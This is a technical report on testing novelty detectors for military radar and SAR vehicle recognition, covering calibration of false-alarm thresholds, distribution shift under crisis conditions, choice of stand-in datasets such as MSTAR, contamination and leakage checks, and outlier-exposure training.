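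In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025), Reehorst, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and Schniter offer a remedy that suits a contract better. Their procedure searches for a stricter threshold that keeps the true false-alarm rate below the target with a stated confidence. For 90 per cent confidence that the rate is at most 0.1 per cent, the tester needs at least 2,302 calibration inputs. With exactly that many, the tester must again use the highest score as the threshold. Reducing the typical error in the false-alarm rate to a tenth of the target takes about 100,000 inputs.

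### Why consecutive radar frames count for less

Those numbers are valid only if the inputs are independent, but radar frames taken a second apart show nearly the same sea and the same ships. If each scene lasts 20 frames, 1,000 frames contain only 50 scenes, and one unusual fishing boat can produce the 20 highest scores.

Dependence over time breaks exchangeability, but its effect on the average false-alarm rate can be small. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, simulated data with a short memory and found that the error in the guarantee was roughly proportional to the memory length divided by n. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) also finds only mild deviations if the memory is short and the statistics of the data do not change.

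The rate on a single recording is much less predictable. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, worked out how much it can vary, which depends on how strongly an alarm in one frame predicts alarms in later ones. Suppose the correlation between alarms is 0.9 for neighbouring frames, 0.81 for frames two apart, and so on. The variance of the rate is then (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19 times what it would be for independent frames, so 19,000 frames are worth about 1,000 independent ones.

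Correlation between frames can decide whether a supplier passes. Suppose a tester sets a detector's false-alarm rate to 1 per cent on 10,000 frames and then measures 2 per cent on the next 10,000. If the frames are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 percentage points, so the increase is seven standard errors and the detector is out of calibration. With the correlations above, the standard error is 0.61 points, so the increase is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance.

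A tester can estimate the true standard error by cutting the calibration recording into long blocks and measuring how much the false-alarm rate varies between them. Zhai and colleagues proved that this works when the dependence fades fast enough. When it fades very slowly, as it might in weather that lasts for weeks, the errors may not follow a bell curve, and the tester needs a different method. It is safer to count sorties than frames, and to keep each sortie entirely within either the calibration set or the test set.

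### What a crisis does to the threshold

Even a million frames recorded over a quiet sea will not calibrate a detector for use under jamming. In a crisis the enemy jams sensors, and friendly forces disperse to sites where nobody has recorded the background. Merchant ships crowd into some waters and avoid others, and crews switch their sensors to modes they rarely use in training. Whether these conditions are defined as normal or novel in a claim about the detector, the crew still needs it to pick out a new launcher among known vehicles.

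The conformal guarantee does not cover these inputs, because they come from a different source than the calibration set. Statisticians have developed weighted versions for shifted data, but as Barber and Pananjady note, these correct for a shift the user already knows.

The table shows how much a shift can degrade a detector's performance. In peacetime, normal inputs' scores follow N(0,1). The novelty's scores follow N(5,1) in both peacetime and crisis. In one crisis, all normal scores rise by one standard deviation. In another, their mean stays at 0 but their standard deviation grows to 1.5.

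| Normal scores | Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 10,000 normal inputs | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 3.09 | 0.1% | 10 | 97% |
| Crisis, shifted up | 3.09 | 1.8% | 183 | 97% |
| Crisis, shifted up | 4.09 | 0.1% | 10 | 82% |
| Crisis, more spread out | 3.09 | 2.0% | 197 | 97% |
| Crisis, more spread out | 4.64 | 0.1% | 10 | 64% |

A unit whose analysts can investigate ten false alarms a day cannot keep the peacetime threshold in either crisis. Raising the threshold brings the workload back down, but it also increases the share of novelties the detector misses from 3 per cent to 18 per cent in one crisis and 36 per cent in the other. False alarms had risen by almost the same amount in both crises before the change. A detection rate therefore applies only to one background and one threshold, and a supplier who quotes 97 per cent should state both.

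The table also assumes that the crisis does not change the novelty's scores. If jamming raises them by one as well, detection at 4.09 returns to 97 per cent. If jamming hides the features that made the novelty strange and its scores fall by one, detection drops to 46 per cent. False alarms and detection can also fall together, and the crew would notice only that the detector raised fewer alarms. For example, a sensor mode that blurs every image might lower all scores by one. At the old threshold, false alarms would then almost disappear, but detection would fall to 82 per cent.

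Recalibrating on live data can also raise the threshold so far that the detector misses the signals it is meant to catch. With 9,999 recent inputs and α at 0.001, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If the enemy has already switched on a new radar, and the 20 highest-scoring inputs come from it, the threshold falls in the middle of that radar's scores and the detector misses about half of its later signals. A second target in a CFAR window raises the detection threshold in the same way. Someone therefore has to inspect the highest-scoring inputs before they enter the calibration set, at a time when analysts are busiest.

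Dispersal adds variation between sensors. *Distribution Bounds on the Conditional ROC in a Poisson Field of Interferers* (Ghatak, 2025) models radars that share one threshold but face different, randomly placed sources of interference. In one example, the average false-alarm rate was 17 per cent, but more than 60 per cent of the radars had a higher rate. The average detection rate was 90 per cent, and 28 per cent of the radars fell below it. The model is theoretical and its false-alarm rates are far higher than an operator would accept, but the variation it shows is a good reason to ask for each sensor's results separately.

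Experiments on real and simulated data suggest that the shifts can be larger than those in the table. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, the threshold was meant to flag 1 per cent of images. It flagged 1.0 to 1.7 per cent of the reference set, but 18 to 30 per cent of measured MSTAR images with two of the networks, and 45 to 94 per cent of another set, SAMPLE, across four networks. The classifiers identified the vehicles in both sets very well on average, so most of these flags would have sent analysts to check vehicles that the classifier had already named correctly.

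A novelty detector that uses a network's confidence as its score could also fail in the opposite way, by missing a change in the background. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, trained eight networks to tell targets from sea clutter, two for each of four levels of sea state, and tested each network on 70 other measured recordings. When the clutter changed, the networks' confidence often stayed high while they made mistakes. Error rates estimated from average confidence were off by an average of 32 percentage points, with equal weight given to recordings with low and high error rates.

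Zang and colleagues' own method, which compares the network's outputs with the proportions of targets and clutter in the training data, was off by 2.2 points, a large improvement for recordings like these. It would be less reliable in a crisis that changed those proportions, for example by tripling the number of ships at sea. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss errors that leave the overall proportions unchanged.

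P-values can also reveal a change of background while a detector is in service. On normal data they spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas a crisis that raises scores pushes them towards 0. Combining them requires care because they all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues showed that Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, can give a false warning 20.5 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent when there are three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs. They also provide a correction.

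### Measuring detection at a controlled false-alarm rate

Some recent radar research already reports results in the form a tester needs. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, trained an autoencoder on echoes without targets, so that any target counted as a novelty. They set the threshold on separate target-free data to give a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, then measured how the detection rate rose with the strength of the target's echo. They used simulated noise and two recordings of sea clutter from the South African coast.

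Detection was harder in recordings of the real sea. On both recordings, the autoencoder alone did worse than a standard adaptive detector for targets with little apparent motion, which are the hardest to separate from waves. It improved after the team rescaled each input by the statistics of neighbouring ranges, much as CFAR does with power. Combining the two detectors then gave the best results. On one recording, the combination reached a detection rate of about 80 per cent with 1 to 2 decibels less signal than the standard detector needed, or roughly 20 to 37 per cent less power.

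*Radar Detection through Rectified Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate, on simulated noise only. This rate is convenient for research because it needs fewer calibration samples, but it is high for operations. The South African recordings have 96 range steps and the detectors used 16 speed bins, so each complete look covers 1,536 cells and produces about 15 false alarms. A buyer can learn little from detection at 1 per cent about detection at 0.01 per cent, where the threshold depends on much rarer background echoes.

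A high AUROC cannot replace such a figure. In one comparison by Reehorst and Schniter, using ordinary photographs, a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.90 detected only 41 per cent of novelties at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. They set the threshold for that rate on the test images, which is fair for comparing methods but does not show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have kept false alarms at 5 per cent.

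### Testing with exercises and degraded sensors

Recordings of large exercises are the closest available substitute for a crisis background. A tester can calibrate the detector on all exercises but one, measure the false-alarm rate on the one left out, and repeat this for each exercise. The individual results matter more than their average. If eleven exercises give 0.2 per cent and a twelfth, with heavy jamming, gives 4 per cent, the average of about 0.5 per cent is not close to any of them. For each exercise, the tester should report the false-alarm rate at the peacetime threshold, the threshold that restores the permitted rate, and the detection rate for stand-ins at that new threshold.

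The stand-ins have to be subject to the same conditions as the background. A clean image of a withheld launcher, tested against a jammed background, may stand out because it is clean. Exercise recordings also need careful labels, since an unfamiliar decoy or a visiting ally's radar may be a real novelty, and flagging it would then be correct.

Degraded-sensor data fill some of the gaps between exercises. A crew can record familiar vehicles with part of the antenna switched off, at reduced power or in a seldom-used mode. Software can also degrade old recordings by adding noise or deleting pulses, which is cheaper and lets the tester increase the damage in steps until the false-alarm rate exceeds its limit. However, strong jamming can overload a receiver's amplifier and distort every later stage, and adding noise to a finished image does not reproduce this. The tester should check at least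 a few of the software-degraded recordings against recordings from a sensor with the same fault.

Both sources leave out much. Exercise planners limit jamming to protect civilian users of the spectrum, commanders keep their own reserve modes switched off, and merchant ships do not flee as they might in a crisis. The opposing side usually consists of friendly forces with familiar equipment, and testers rarely see jamming, dispersal and sensor damage together. Simulated crisis scenarios can combine them, if the simulated background is realistic enough.

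A dozen exercises can establish only a weak limit on false alarms. By the conformal formula, if a thirteenth exercise is exchangeable with the first twelve, the chance that its false-alarm rate exceeds the worst so far is at most 1 in 13, or about 8 per cent. This limit does not apply to a real crisis, which is not exchangeable with exercises because an enemy chooses its conditions.

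## Choosing datasets to stand in for unknown threats

A tester can set a threshold with normal data alone but needs novelties to measure a detection rate, and the easiest to obtain are in existing datasets. The choice of dataset matters a great deal, because a detector can look almost perfect on handwritten digits and do little better than chance on a new vehicle.

Researchers sort the choices by how closely they resemble the normal data. Far novelty plainly does not resemble them, and near novelty does. For a recogniser of military vehicles in SAR images, the main choices run from far to near as follows:

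- unrelated images, such as photographs, handwritten digits or random noise
- other radar scenes, such as ships, parked aircraft or empty ground, often from a different radar
- other vehicles, measured or simulated, such as civilian cars and trucks
- a withheld class, meaning a vehicle type that the tester removes from the classifier's own training data

A secret launcher would probably be a near novelty. It is likely to sit on a truck or tank hull, and the same radar would image it on the same sort of ground as the vehicles around it. Far stand-ins are still useful because a faulty receiver can feed the classifier something close to noise.

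### MSTAR and the withheld class

The usual source of withheld classes is MSTAR, the public dataset from which Lee and Kim took their ten vehicle types, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released it in the late 1990s. Each image is a small crop with one vehicle at its centre. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on 3,671 of these images, which correctly classified 99.1 per cent of 3,203 test images. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a larger and newer vehicle dataset, argues that such scores do not show that recognition is solved, because MSTAR's images were taken in ideal conditions.

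To withhold the T-62, the tester deletes every image of it from the training set, retrains the classifier on the other nine types, refits the detector and sets the threshold on fresh images of those nine. The T-62 images then serve as novelties. Repeating the procedure for each type gives ten detection rates. Each rate is worth reporting separately, because Lee and Kim's result changed a lot when they swapped the known and unknown halves of the set.

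If the tester withholds only one type of vehicle, similar types remain in the training data. When the T-62 is withheld but the T-72 is not, the features of T-62 images may fall among those of the T-72, much as the features of dog images fell among those of cats in Li and colleagues' experiment. Withholding both tanks widens the gap between known and unknown vehicles, which should make detection easier. An official who fears a new version of a familiar tank needs the result from withholding one tank, while an official who fears a wholly new class of vehicle can learn more from withholding both.

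Developers also want outlier examples for training. Sisti and Bennette (2022), in *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition*, compared ways of obtaining them and made recommendations for overhead imagery and SAR. They reason that suitable features are hard to find ready-made, so developers use outlier examples to help a network learn them. Gao, Huang and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition in SAR Targets* (2025), made artificial examples by generating points in sparsely populated regions near the classifier's decision boundaries and adding noise to them. A dataset that supplied outlier examples for training can't later serve as an unseen novelty, so the tester should reserve some datasets before the developer chooses any.

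### How detection changes from far to near

One experiment covers nearly the whole range. In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023) trained a classifier on seven MSTAR types, chosen at random in each run, and used the other three as withheld classes. The classifier received between 1 and 25 labelled images of each known type. It used features that a network had learned from about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, of which nine-tenths showed ships and none showed MSTAR vehicles. The other stand-ins were random noise, handwritten digits and three sets of simulated vehicles, each with a different background. The novelty score was a version of classifier confidence.

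Inkawhich trained each classifier both with and without outlier exposure, which teaches the classifier to be unconfident on the unlabelled images. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over 250 runs.

| Stand-in | Ordinary training, 1 image per type | Ordinary training, 25 images | Outlier exposure, 1 image | Outlier exposure, 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.151 | 0.222 | 0.941 | 0.958 |
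| Random noise | 0.421 | 0.213 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Simulated vehicles, roads | 0.596 | 0.683 | 0.932 | 0.973 |
| Simulated vehicles, medium background | 0.555 | 0.612 | 0.884 | 0.936 |
| Simulated vehicles, grass | 0.448 | 0.525 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Withheld MSTAR types | 0.541 | 0.817 | 0.560 | 0.840 |

With outlier exposure and one labelled image per type, the detector does well on every stand-in except withheld vehicles, where it is barely better than chance. A supplier who averaged the results for all six stand-ins would still report an AUROC of 0.86. More labelled images raise the result for withheld vehicles to 0.84 and change the other results much less, so progress on the far stand-ins is weak evidence of progress on the near ones.

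Even an AUROC of 0.84 implies only modest detection at a useful false-alarm rate. If the scores of normal and novel images followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would detect about 18 per cent of novel images at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With the AUROC of 0.973 for simulated vehicles on roads, it would detect about 65 per cent.

Far novelties can be hard to detect, however. After ordinary training with 25 images per type, the classifier was usually more confident about random noise than about real vehicles, although it separated withheld vehicles from known ones fairly well. Inkawhich calls this surprising and leaves the explanation to later work. The result is a good reason to run the far tests as well, since they take almost no effort and a failure in service would be embarrassing.

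The averages also hide variation among the withheld types. There are 120 ways to choose three types out of ten, and the values for some of these combinations could be much lower than the average of 0.84.

Inkawhich also looked at known vehicles that the radar had imaged from a steeper angle, 30 degrees instead of the 17 in training. Their scores largely overlapped with those of withheld vehicles, so a threshold that caught most withheld vehicles would also have flagged most of the known ones at 30 degrees.

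*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* reports the same sensitivity to angle in a later SAR experiment. The detector flagged every photograph and every noise image. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it also flagged 82 to 96 per cent of 114 images of two known vehicle types at about 30 degrees, depending on the network. The network with the most flags still classified 81 per cent of the 114 images correctly, while another, with 88 per cent flagged, classified only 26 per cent correctly. If a tester had used new vehicles at 30 degrees as stand-ins, a detection rate of 90 per cent would have looked excellent, even though the detector flagged known vehicles at that angle about as often.

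### Detecting the site instead of the object

When a stand-in comes from a different source, the ground, the radar and the image processing may change along with the angle, and a detector can flag any of these changes without reacting to the vehicle. The three simulated sets in Inkawhich's table differ in background, and with 25 images per type the AUROC falls from 0.973 on roads to 0.872 on grass. MSTAR's vehicles stood in a grass field, so part of what the detector picked up may have been the road.

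To measure how much information the ground carries, Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128 by 128 MSTAR image, in both training and testing, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still classified the missing vehicle correctly in 73.3 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes the effect partly to the strength of the vehicle's echo relative to the ground's. This relative strength follows similar patterns in the training and test images.

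The newer dataset has the same problem. *ATRNet-STAR* covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, and Shaya's network classified 63.3 per cent of images correctly with the vehicle blanked out, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. That figure may be somewhat inflated. The official split divides the images at random, and images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so some test images probably have close copies in the training set. A second split avoids this by testing on scenes absent from training. On that split, the network scored 22.8 per cent on whole images and 30.8 per cent on the vehicle alone, so including the ground reduced its accuracy.

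These are classification results, but distance-based detectors use the same features. The results matter for tests that withhold a class as well as tests that use stand-ins from other sites. If the vehicle type can be identified from the ground in MSTAR images, images of a withheld type also show unfamiliar ground, and a detector might flag them for that reason alone.

The tester can use masking to check directly how much the background contributes. The tester trains one copy of the system on background-only images of the normal types and another on vehicle-only images, then runs the withheld-class test on each. If the background-only copy has an AUROC near 0.5, the background can explain little of the original result, but if it reaches 0.75, the background may explain much of it. The vehicle-only copy shows how well the detector could do without the background. Shaya's precautions are worth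 copying. The blanked square is the same size for every vehicle, so its size doesn't reveal the vehicle's type, and where vehicles are off-centre, an extra network receives only the square's position. On *ATRNet-STAR* that network reached 5.2 per cent, so position alone revealed little.

A stronger check is to record some known vehicles at the same site and with the same sensor as the stand-ins, when the tester can arrange it. The invented figures below illustrate why.

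| Share flagged | Usual site | Other site |
|---|---|---|
| Known vehicles | 1% | 85% |
| New vehicles | 12% | 88% |

A tester who used only the new vehicles from the other site would report a detection rate of 88 per cent. Results for the known vehicles show that the change of site accounts for nearly all of that rate. At the usual site, where the crew will work, the detector catches one new vehicle in eight.

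If nobody can move vehicles, the tester should at least match the sensor across datasets. Among the public sets that Zhou and colleagues list, *ATRNet-STAR* has a resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 metres, the simulated vehicle set SAMPLE has a resolution of 0.3 metres, and a set of satellite images of aircraft has a resolution of 1 metre and uses a different frequency band. Software can blur the finer images to the coarser resolution, but it cannot change the band. The test also should not count detecting an unusual viewing angle as a success, because the radar already records the angle. Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst when its angle is too far from that of the nearest reference images.

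### Known objects among the supposed novelties

A set of supposed novelties may contain objects that the classifier already knows. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected by hand 400 random images from each of the sets that researchers use to test detectors for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A known class appeared in 59.5 per cent of the images from a set of places, 57.0 per cent of those from a set of plant, fungus and animal species, and 2.5 per cent of those from the cleanest set.

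Some of the mistakes were in the labels, such as treating "hayfield" as a new class when "hay" was already a known one. Others were accidental, such as an aeroplane appearing in a picture labelled "sky".

Contamination lowers the measured detection rate in a predictable way. If a share c of the stand-ins is really normal, the true detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is α, the tester will measure on average

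measured rate = (1 − c) × d + c × α

If a fifth of the novelty set is contaminated, a detector that catches 90 per cent of true novelties and has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent will have a measured detection rate of about 72 per cent. On the set of places, a detector that caught every true novelty and had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would appear to catch only 43 per cent.

Contamination also affects some detectors more than others, because a better network is more likely to recognise the known object in an image, and this is counted as an error. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from the species set, the share of novelties missed fell by 33 percentage points for the Mahalanobis distance and by 26 for the confidence score, so the difference between the two methods had looked smaller than it was.

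Testers can check whether known objects have contaminated the stand-ins by inspecting a random sample. If none of 400 randomly chosen stand-ins contains a known object, the contamination is below about 0.75 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Inspecting only the images that the detector missed would find most of the mistakes, but deleting those alone raises any detector's score, because contaminated images that it flagged still count as successes. A person cannot identify every vehicle in a SAR image by eye, so radar testers should rely on the collectors' records of what stood where. Inkawhich took a simpler precaution and removed the simulated bulldozers and tanks because they might have been too similar to those in MSTAR.

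Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as normal if it contains any known object, even in the background. A military tester should not use that rule for larger scenes, because the crew wants the detector to flag a new launcher even when it is parked beside a known truck.

### A withheld class that is still in the training data

Withholding a class to stand in for an unknown threat fails if some of its images remain in the detector's training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes such a case, found in an audit of a detector for scanned documents. The test treated office memos as the novelty, and the AUROC was 0.326, far worse than chance. The developer had trained the classifier on memos, and those training images were also in the data that defined "normal" for the detector. The detector scored documents by their distance from the bulk of that data, so it correctly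 scored memos as familiar, and the test counted this as failure. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained, the AUROC for memos rose to 0.911.

A leak of this kind leaves a recognisable pattern. A linear separator with access to the labels, like the oracle of Li and colleagues, separated memos from other documents perfectly because the classifier had learned to do so, but every detector without the labels did badly. Balachandran therefore treats a test as suspect if the separator's AUROC is close to 1 and the best detector's is below 0.65. On 52 photograph tests with known answers, this rule flagged 18 of the 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of the 32 clean tests.

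The rule is quick to apply because it doesn't require retraining the classifier, but nobody has established that 0.65 is the right limit for radar. The tester should score the separator on images it wasn't fitted to, because with many features and few images it can separate almost anything it was fitted to. When a result looks suspicious under the rule, the tester can settle the question by comparing the training files with the test files and then retraining without the class.

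Other leaks make a detector look better than it is, so they won't show up as a low AUROC. If near-duplicates of the training images end up in the normal test set, the novelties stand out too easily. Splitting the images by vehicle, or by sortie as with the calibration data, avoids this. The developer may also have used the withheld vehicle to tune the detector or pretrain its feature network. Inkawhich stated that none of the test stand-ins were in the pretraining set, and a buyer should ask every supplier for the same statement and a list of the files.

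### Resemblance that has nothing to do with the threat

Even a clean, properly withheld stand-in may be easy to detect for a reason that does not apply to the real threat. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks of medical and industrial photographs. In one test, a classifier judged reddish skin lesions, and the novelty was ink that a doctor had drawn on the skin. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink, which is similar in colour to the lesions, than for black ink.

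Most methods were worse at detecting ink when its colour differed from the lesion's, though most people would expect the opposite. To make sure that colour was the cause, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the colour charts in other skin images without changing their texture. Most methods again did worse when the chart's colour differed from the lesion's.

An experiment on chest X-rays changed which features the classifier learned. The classifier identified enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and its novelty detector was better at finding small bright squares than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifier, the detector became better at finding the dark squares.

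Performance fell most for methods that use the classifier's inner features. On the real skin images, their AUROC was on average 7.1 percentage points lower for dissimilar colours than for similar ones, compared with 1.5 points lower for confidence-based methods. This is probably because colour varies a lot among normal skin images, so the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to even a large change of colour.

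Anthony and colleagues did not test radar, and SAR images have no colour, so the obvious counterpart is brightness. A classifier trained on tanks may have learned to use the bright points in their images. A withheld vehicle with many bright points might then be easier to detect than a launcher shaped to scatter radar energy away. The tester can check this by adapting the recolouring experiment, multiplying the brightness of the stand-in vehicle's pixels by a half, two and four while leaving the ground unchanged, and measuring the detection rate each time. If the rate hardly changes, brightness does not explain the result. If it ranges from, say, 40 to 90 per cent, the report should give the whole range, and an intelligence analyst can estimate where in that range the secret launcher would fall. The tester can vary size or orientation in the same way.

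### Rankings that change with the dataset

The errors above often affect two detectors differently, so they matter even to a buyer who wants only to pick the better one. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared three popular methods and one of their own on 16 pairs of normal and novel photograph sets. No method beat any other on all 16. With the full training data, the Mahalanobis distance did better than ODIN, a refined confidence score, on 12 pairs. With a tenth of the training data, it did better on only 3, probably because it needs many examples to estimate how the features vary together.

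Two toy datasets show why no method can be best on every dataset. In one, the novelties lie far from all normal points and from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is very confident there, so the confidence score has an AUROC of 0, while a distance score has 1. In the other, the novelties lie near the boundary and close to a few stray normal points, so the confidence score has an AUROC of 1 and the distance score only 0.325.

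The disagreement persists with newer methods, but it now looks less random. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores and sorted the novel datasets into near, middle and far groups by measured distance. On convolutional networks, the energy score and similar scores did best on near novelties, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as distance increased. On vision transformers, a newer type of network, scores based on reconstruction error often did best. Merging the middle and far groups hid some of the top-performing scores, so a near/far division may be too coarse for choosing a detector.

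Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would work well from the geometry of a trained classifier, without using any novelties. The prediction worked well between two related convolutional networks. On vision transformers and on models trained on ImageNet, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well as the predicted one, so a radar tester cannot yet rely on the method.

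The tester can rehearse the choice of detector by leaving out one stand-in family, picking the detector with the best average on the rest, and measuring how far it falls short of the best detector on the missing family. Balachandran's corrected document tests give enough figures for an example, with three detectors and four withheld classes. The Mahalanobis distance has the best average on any three of the classes, and on the fourth it scores at most 0.008 AUROC below the best detector. However, its own AUROC ranges from 0.862 to 0.937 depending on the class. In that case the buyer could be fairly confident about which detector to choose, but much less confident about quoting a single figure for its performance. If the rehearsal shows large losses instead, the buyer cannot use the stand-ins to decide which detector is better, and has to justify the choice by what the threat is likely to look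 like.

### What a varied set of datasets establishes

A varied set of datasets works best for finding faults. If the detector misses one withheld tank, and the tester has ruled out contamination and leaks, that is enough to refute a claim that it catches new armoured vehicles, even if it does well on ships and noise.

When a detector passes, the test has measured its detection rate for each family in the set, under the sensor, site and threshold used, and how much that rate varies between families, which an average would hide. The number of families matters more here than the number of images. Ten thousand images of three withheld vehicles are still only three examples of what a new vehicle can be like. Images of digits, everyday photographs and noise together add little more than one easy test.

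Varied datasets also help rule out shortcuts. A detector that reacts to road surfaces may do well on one dataset, but it will struggle to flag new vehicles on grass, on roads and in factory yards while accepting known ones in all three. Success at every site, with known vehicles as controls, is therefore good evidence that the detector responds to the vehicles themselves. The tester has to change one thing at a time, because if a dataset differs from the normal data in every respect, the tester can't tell which difference the detector responded to.

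All of this evidence concerns vehicles that somebody was able to image and willing to release. Predicting the detection rate for a new family of vehicles takes a further calculation, which has to assume that the new family resembles those already tested. Public datasets give weak support for that assumption because they contain many civilian trucks and Soviet-designed vehicles and very little that an enemy has tried to hide.

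## Training on outliers without spoiling the test

A developer can also train the detector on the datasets that a tester uses as stand-ins for the unobtainable novelties, and this often improves the detector. Those datasets can't then serve as unseen novelties, so an armed force with a dozen sets of unusual vehicles has to decide which to give the developer and which to keep for testing.

### How outlier exposure works

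The usual way to train on stand-ins is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced. The classifier learns from two streams of data at once. Normal inputs carry labels, and the classifier learns to name them as usual. Outliers carry no labels, and the classifier learns to give every known class the same probability. For a normal input x with label y and an outlier x′, the loss is

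loss = −log p(y | x) + λ × H(U; p(x′))

H(U; p(x′)) = −(1/k) × [log p(class 1 | x′) + … + log p(class k | x′)]

Here k is the number of classes, λ is a weight, and H is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U and the classifier's output. H reaches its minimum, log k, when the classifier assigns every class the same probability.

The three-vehicle recogniser classified the new missile launcher as a T-72 with a probability of 95 per cent. The launcher's outlier term is 2.72, and the minimum is 1.10. If images of the launcher are in the outlier set, each training step lowers the raw score of any class whose probability is above one third and raises the others. The classifier's confidence on the launcher falls, so a detector that uses confidence as its score can flag it.

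Raising the weight λ lowers the classifier's confidence on outliers, but also on normal images that resemble them. If there are three classes, and T-72s and outliers produce a certain kind of image equally often, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives such an image a T-72 probability of (1 + λ/3)/(1 + λ). This is 78 per cent for a weight of 0.5 and 44 per cent for a weight of 5. The lower confidence on some real T-72s causes more false alarms or requires a stricter threshold. In principle the most probable class stays the same, because the outlier term favours no class, but a real network has limited capacity and may lose accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1 for text, and chose the weights so that the effect on accuracy was negligible.

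The loss does not constrain the classifier on inputs that resemble neither the normal data nor the outliers. Its output on those inputs depends on how it extrapolates, and a secret system may well produce such inputs. By choosing the outliers, the developer has in effect chosen the reference distribution μ that Steinwart and colleagues asked the analyst to make explicit.

Even so, outlier exposure greatly improved detection in the first tests. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a confidence detector that caught 95 per cent of novelties also flagged 34.9 per cent of normal images before outlier exposure, and 9.5 per cent after it. The outliers came from a huge collection of web images, and the test novelties came from other datasets. Training a house-number classifier with photographs of natural scenes as outliers even made it better at flagging emojis.

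Not every outlier set worked. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to images, the network memorised the noise and detected other novelties no better than before. Variety mattered more than quantity. After exposure to 10 outlier classes from a related set, the CIFAR-10 classifier scored 78.5 per cent on a measure that, unlike AUROC, accounts for how rare novelties are. It scored 85.1 per cent with 30 classes and 85.3 per cent with 50.

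Later variants make the outliers harder to tell from normal data. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes *mixture outlier exposure*, which blends a normal image with an outlier and trains the classifier to be unsure about the blend. But when Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest novelties and fell slightly on simple ones such as noise.

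### Why the gains shrink on harder tests

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that the method did very well on standard benchmarks but struggled on larger ones. With CIFAR-10 as normal data, it raised the average AUROC of a confidence score on six novelty sets from 0.934 to 0.986. They then built a larger benchmark with new classes of objects, birds, cars and aircraft, and altered images of known objects. The table gives the AUROC of a detector that uses the classifier's highest raw score. For aircraft, it shows the easier of two sets of unknown types.

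| Training | Whole benchmark | New aircraft types |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0.827 | 0.907 |
| Outliers from photographs of places | 0.789 | 0.884 |
| Outliers from 15 million web photographs | 0.715 | 0.742 |

The larger outlier set did by far the most damage on the aircraft, the part of the benchmark closest to a military recognition task. Training on photographs of places, however, slightly improved the detection of new object classes in the easier part of the main set.

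Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlap between the training outliers and the test novelties. On both small and large benchmarks, AUROC fell as the distance between the two in feature space grew. A correlation across a few outlier sets is modest evidence, but another experiment supports the explanation. When they replaced the usual 300,000 random images with the 15 million web photographs on the small benchmark, the results got worse. The test novelties were the same in both runs, so the near-perfect scores depended on having the right outliers. A tester who already knows what the test contains can choose such outliers, but nobody can do this for a secret radar.

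Other studies agree. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which differ a lot from photographs. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural photographs are not very informative as outliers when the task is to find manufacturing defects. *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns of a bias towards outlier types already seen, and *BootOOD* (2025) says that even carefully chosen outliers may not match the fine distinctions that near novelties require. Both papers promote methods that don't use outliers, so the researchers had a reason to stress the drawbacks, but experiments by Wang and colleagues support their claims. A survey of driving systems, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), notes that little research has examined the choice of outliers.

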